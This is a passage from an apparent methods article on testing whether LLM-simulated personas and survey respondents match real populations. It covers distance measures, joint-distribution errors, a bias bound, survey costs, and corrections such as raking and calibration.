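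Distances also depend on how finely the researcher divides the population. With single years of age there are 2,754 cells, and the TVD from the April register rises from 0.0181 to 0.0421. Some of the increase is noise, since small cells vary more by chance. After raking, the distance is 0.0219, while random draws from the official figures give 0.0167 to 0.0179. A TVD is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of cells and how much noise to expect at that level of detail.

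### Correct totals, wrong combinations

Matching the totals for each attribute leaves most of the full distribution undetermined. For sex, age and province, the totals fix 1 + 5 + 16 = 22 numbers, because the last share in each list follows from the others. The full distribution over 204 cells has 203 numbers that can vary, so 181 of them could still be wrong.

The Korean personas did well on these three attributes but badly on some others. NVIDIA states that its generator treats sex, income, education and field of study as separate influences on occupation, without interactions. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared the resulting combinations with official data:

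| | Personas | Official data |
|---|---|---|
| Women among managers | 39.5% | 18.8% |
| Women among plant and machine operators | 29.3% | 9.7% |
| Women among clerical workers | 40.9% | 52.8% |
| Education graduates in professional jobs | 40.2% | 83.0% |
| Engineering graduates in plant and machine jobs | 3.8% | 18.1% |

The rate of military service was wrong too. South Korea conscripts young men, and Bae estimates that 26% to 29% of men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty. Among male personas aged 19 to 25, the share is 1.1%, lower than among those in their early thirties. Reading personas one at a time would not reveal this error, because a young man who isn't in the army is believable.

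Some of these comparisons are uncertain. The graduate figures come from a 2018 survey of people who had recently left university, although the gaps did not shrink when Bae compared only personas of a similar age and education. The occupation results depend on how the researcher sorts 2,120 job titles into nine classes. Bae required the link between sex and occupation to be at least 70% as strong as in the official data. It was 58% as strong with automatic sorting, which fails, and 71% to 73% with reviewed labels, which narrowly passes. With both methods, far too many of the managers and machine operators among the personas were women.

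Simulated answers can have the same fault. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Phi-3, answer World Values Survey questions as members of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They either named the group in the prompt or used OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3 versions each trained on Reddit posts by members of one group. OpinionGPT generally came closer than prompting to the real answers on individual questions.

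They then tested whether the simulated answers to different questions were related as they are in reality, for example whether groups that value family more also respect authority more. The correlation between the real and simulated patterns was only 0.09 for OpinionGPT and 0.16 for prompting, so OpinionGPT reproduced these relationships less well even though its totals were better. Shuffling the real answers to destroy any pattern gave a correlation of about zero. Two random halves of the real survey correlated at 0.999, so noise in the survey can't explain the low scores. However, the test covers only one small model, and each correlation is based on just ten overlapping groups.

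In *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether data from 15 models reproduced five types of statistical pattern in seven social surveys. The models had clear limitations when the prompts contained little information about each person, but preliminary results suggest that specialized training helps.

### Comparing a score with a model that ignores demographics

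A simulation can score well without any knowledge of how groups differ. In the invented community, 70% of high earners and 40% of everyone else support the proposal, so overall support is 49.6%. A model that ignores income and predicts 49.6% for both groups gets the overall figure right, but its estimate is 20.4 points too low for high earners and 9.6 points too high for everyone else. The average error across the two groups is 15 points. If accuracy is 1 minus the average error, this model scores 0.85.

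da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, use this definition of accuracy, with an error measure that also accounts for the order of the answers. They add two further scores, one for whether the simulated groups differ from each other by the right amount, and one for whether the right groups are similar or different. They multiply the three scores and take the cube root, so a model that gives every group the same answers gets zero overall.

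The tests used World Values Survey questions about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust, with as many as 687 demographic groups. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median accuracy was 0.83, but the median score for whether the right groups differed was only 0.06. The models would have looked fairly good on accuracy alone. Training models on Mexican survey answers brought their answers closer to the Mexican average but, if anything, slightly lowered their overall score within Mexico.

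A stricter test compares the simulation with a statistical model that reproduces the relationships in survey data without a language model. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a result by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė in which such a model matched the best simulated respondents. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) includes five baselines without a language model to make the same kind of comparison. If a simulation can't beat these baselines, the language model may not be making the results any more accurate.

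A demographic tree needs a baseline that ignores the topic, like the random draw from the World Values Survey in HAG's tests.

### Getting a reference for an online community

No census covers the people who discuss a topic online, so the researcher usually has to survey them, and must first decide how much each person counts. Each member should count once if the simulation is about a vote, but in proportion to how much they post if it is about what readers see. Drawing random posts instead of random accounts makes someone with 50 posts 50 times as likely to be chosen as someone with one.

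For a public network, the researcher can list every account that posted on the topic during a set period, choose some at random, and send them a short questionnaire that uses the same categories as the demographic tree. This method misses people who only read posts, so simulating them requires another way to find them.

The cost depends mainly on how many people reply. The prices and reply rate here are assumptions, with one in ten people replying and a payment of $5 for each completed questionnaire:

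| Replies | Invitations | Payments | Margin of error for a 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 250 | $125 | 18 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | $500 | 9 points |
| 400 | 4,000 | $2,000 | 4.5 points |

Staff time and any ethical review would add to the cost. Twenty-five replies would be enough to show that a model is wrong if it puts the share of graduates at 70% when the true share is 30%. But some communities are too small to provide many replies. Bluesky's Political Science feed had only 46 authors, so the researcher would have to invite all of them and might get five replies.

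The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. If graduates are twice as likely to reply, a community with 30% graduates will appear to have 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.70) = 46%. Sending more invitations won't fix this. The researcher can compare people who replied at once with those who needed reminders, or check whether both groups post equally often, but neither check can rule out the problem.

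A cheaper method is to infer people's attributes from their posts. Human readers can record only what people reveal, and people who mention their age or job may differ from those who don't. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to fill the gaps, but this risks comparing one model's assumptions with another's.

A researcher who surveys 100 members could also ask them about the proposal, which would estimate support to within about 10 percentage points. The simulation is only worth having if it can do something the survey can't, such as test many versions of the proposal or show how members might influence each other. Researchers can then use one demographic survey for many simulations until the community changes.

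### Is the error large enough to matter?

A population doesn't have to be perfect, only accurate enough for the decision at hand. For a poll, the researcher can use the bias bound given earlier as a rule:

A result is unsafe if its distance from the point where the decision would change is no greater than TVD × (highest group response − lowest group response), where TVD is the total variation distance between the simulated and real populations.

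In the invented community, the simulation has 48% high earners. Suppose the survey correctly finds 32%, so the TVD for income is 0.16. Support differs by 30 points between high earners and everyone else, so this error could bias the result by 0.16 × 30 = 4.8 points. The simulated result of 54.4% is unsafe because it is only 4.4 points above the 50% needed to pass. In this case, the real community would reject the proposal.

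With 100 survey replies, the true share of high earners could plausibly be as low as 23%, which would raise the TVD to 0.25 and the possible bias to 7.5 points. Before calling a result safe, the researcher should allow for a bias of 7.5 points and also for sampling noise in the simulation.

The rule works only if the comparison includes the attributes that affect people's answers. If the researcher had compared only the shares of men and women and found a perfect match, the rule would have given a bias of zero, and the researcher would have missed the whole error. Comparing education and income together gives a TVD of 0.40 and a limit of 12 points, which is valid but higher than necessary because support depends only on income. A researcher who doesn't know which attributes matter should compare as many together as the reference data allow.

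The rule also assumes that each simulated group answers as its real counterpart would. Song and Hong make the same assumption when they treat their 1.81 points as a limit on bias, and they stress that they did not test it.

With the real income shares, the researcher can correct the result instead of just rejecting it: 0.32 × 70 + 0.68 × 40 = 49.6%. The survey's 9-point margin on income becomes a 2.7-point margin on support (9 × 0.30), so the corrected estimate runs from about 47% to 52%. This estimate is more accurate than the original 54.4% majority, but it leaves the vote too close to call.

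### What each remedy can and can't repair

Multiplying each group's answers by its real share, as in that correction, is a simple form of raking. Other remedies change the answers, the choice of personas, or the information the model receives.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Raking | Real totals for each attribute | Missing kinds of people, or wrong links between attributes |
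| Supervised calibration | Real answers to similar questions | The mix of people |
| Selecting personas to fit a target | A large pool and a known target | Kinds of people missing from the pool |
| Taking demographics from records | Records of the right population | Bias in the descriptions and answers |
| Retrieval | Documents that contain the facts | Shares that nobody has published |

**Raking.** The result depends on which totals the researcher uses. Here is the invented community after raking to the true income shares alone and to the true education shares alone:

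| Per 100 people | Real | Simulated | Raked on income | Raked on education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, high income | 18 | 42 | 28 | 18 |
| Degree, lower income | 12 | 28 | 37 | 12 |
| No degree, high income | 14 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| No degree, lower income | 56 | 24 | 31 | 56 |
| Support for the proposal | 49.6% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 49.6% |

Raking on income corrects the vote but leaves 65% of the simulated population with degrees, so answers would still be wrong on questions where graduates and non-graduates disagree. Raking on education corrects everything, because the share of graduates was the model's only false assumption.

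Raking adjusts each attribute's totals but keeps the links between attributes. If software has combined education and income as if they were unrelated, and both totals are already right, raking changes nothing, so highly paid graduates stay at 9.6% of the population instead of 18%. A researcher who has real figures for every combination of attributes can fix this by weighting each combination directly. For the Korean personas, this reduces the total variation distance over the 204 combinations to zero.

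Neither method can add missing people, such as the uninsured people absent from GPT-4.1's health records. All 204 Korean cells had at least 246 personas, but when age was divided into single years, 25 cells were empty.

Large corrections also make a simulation less precise. The Korean weights ranged only from 0.91 to 1.09, so the loss of precision was negligible. In the invented community, raking on education gives each graduate a weight of 0.43 and everyone else 2.33. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is then only about 570 for 1,000 simulated people. Generating more people from the corrected shares avoids this. It is also the only sound option if the people interact, because changing their weights afterwards can't change the conversations they had.

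Correcting the demographics may not improve the simulated answers much. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias, because those attributes explained too little of how people voted.

*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) uses a related method that reweights complete simulated questionnaires until the totals for each question match a forecast. Keeping each simulated person's answers together helps to preserve the links between those answers. But the forecast also comes from a language model, so any errors in its totals carry over into the result.

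**Supervised calibration** uses real survey data to correct a model's answers. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) trained a regression to predict how groups really answer survey questions from models' estimates, then applied it to new questions. Their score for agreement with real answers rose by 16.3% on average, and one to ten real distributions were often enough to get most of the benefit.

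The correction did not help every group. On questions about science and health, average agreement rose from 70% to 81% for Central Africa but fell from 86% to 83% for Australia and New Zealand. The method also adjusts each answer option separately, ignoring any relationship between them.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with the language models. On the World Values Survey questions, when asked repeatedly for a single answer in different wordings, three of the five main models scored exactly 80.3% after calibration, up from 46.5%, 48.8% and 75.3%. Most likely, the regression produces nearly the same answer whatever the model estimated. A baseline that leaves out the model's estimates would show how much they contribute.

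Calibration does not correct the mix of people in the simulated population. A researcher can instead use a small number of real responses to correct the total directly. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) study this approach in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. It can account for errors in both the mix of people and their answers, but it requires real responses to the question of interest.

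**Selecting personas.** Hu and colleagues built personas from blogs and weighted each one by how common its questionnaire answers are among real people, divided by how common they are in the pool. They sampled personas according to these weights and then refined the match. This reduced the average error by 38% to 50%, depending on the model, compared with the best existing persona sets, though some error remained.

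The method can only choose from people in the pool, and a match on personality doesn't guarantee a match on age or education. For a specific group, such as residents of Hong Kong, Hu and colleagues search the pool for suitable personas and have a language model revise them. The revision improves the fit in their tests, but it can also reintroduce the model's beliefs about the group.

Researchers can take demographics from real records instead of having the language model generate them. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) sampled age, occupation and similar attributes from American census data and used DeepSeek-V3 only to write the life stories. This preserves the real combinations of attributes, but the records have to describe the population being simulated. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their data are old and differ considerably from today's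 population, which mattered little for testing the method but would matter for a forecast.

The life stories can also introduce errors. Bai and colleagues found that the stories were systematically too positive and had to add instructions to counter this. Similar descriptions may have contributed to Li and colleagues' forecast of a Democratic win in every state. For an online community, the only suitable records may come from the researcher's own survey, and the researcher can then base the personas on its respondents.

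Chen and colleagues propose letting the world knowledge model retrieve documents, which could correct a mistaken topic. Retrieval is less promising for correcting demographic shares, because few documents give the proportion of a feed's users who have degrees, and web search worsened estimates in Hobor and colleagues' preliminary test. Nobody appears to have tested retrieval on a demographic tree.

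A model that finds the right totals may still combine them badly. *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data for Patients with Hip Fracture* (2026) gave three current models summary statistics about real patients and had them generate individual records. All three matched the average age of 85.6 to within 0.2 years, but GPT-5.6 Sol got another average badly wrong, at 4.9 instead of 15.9. In all three models' records, correlations that the prompt had not supplied differed substantially from those in the real data. Similarly, a model that reads in a document that 30% of a community's members have degrees would still have to guess how many of those graduates have high incomes.
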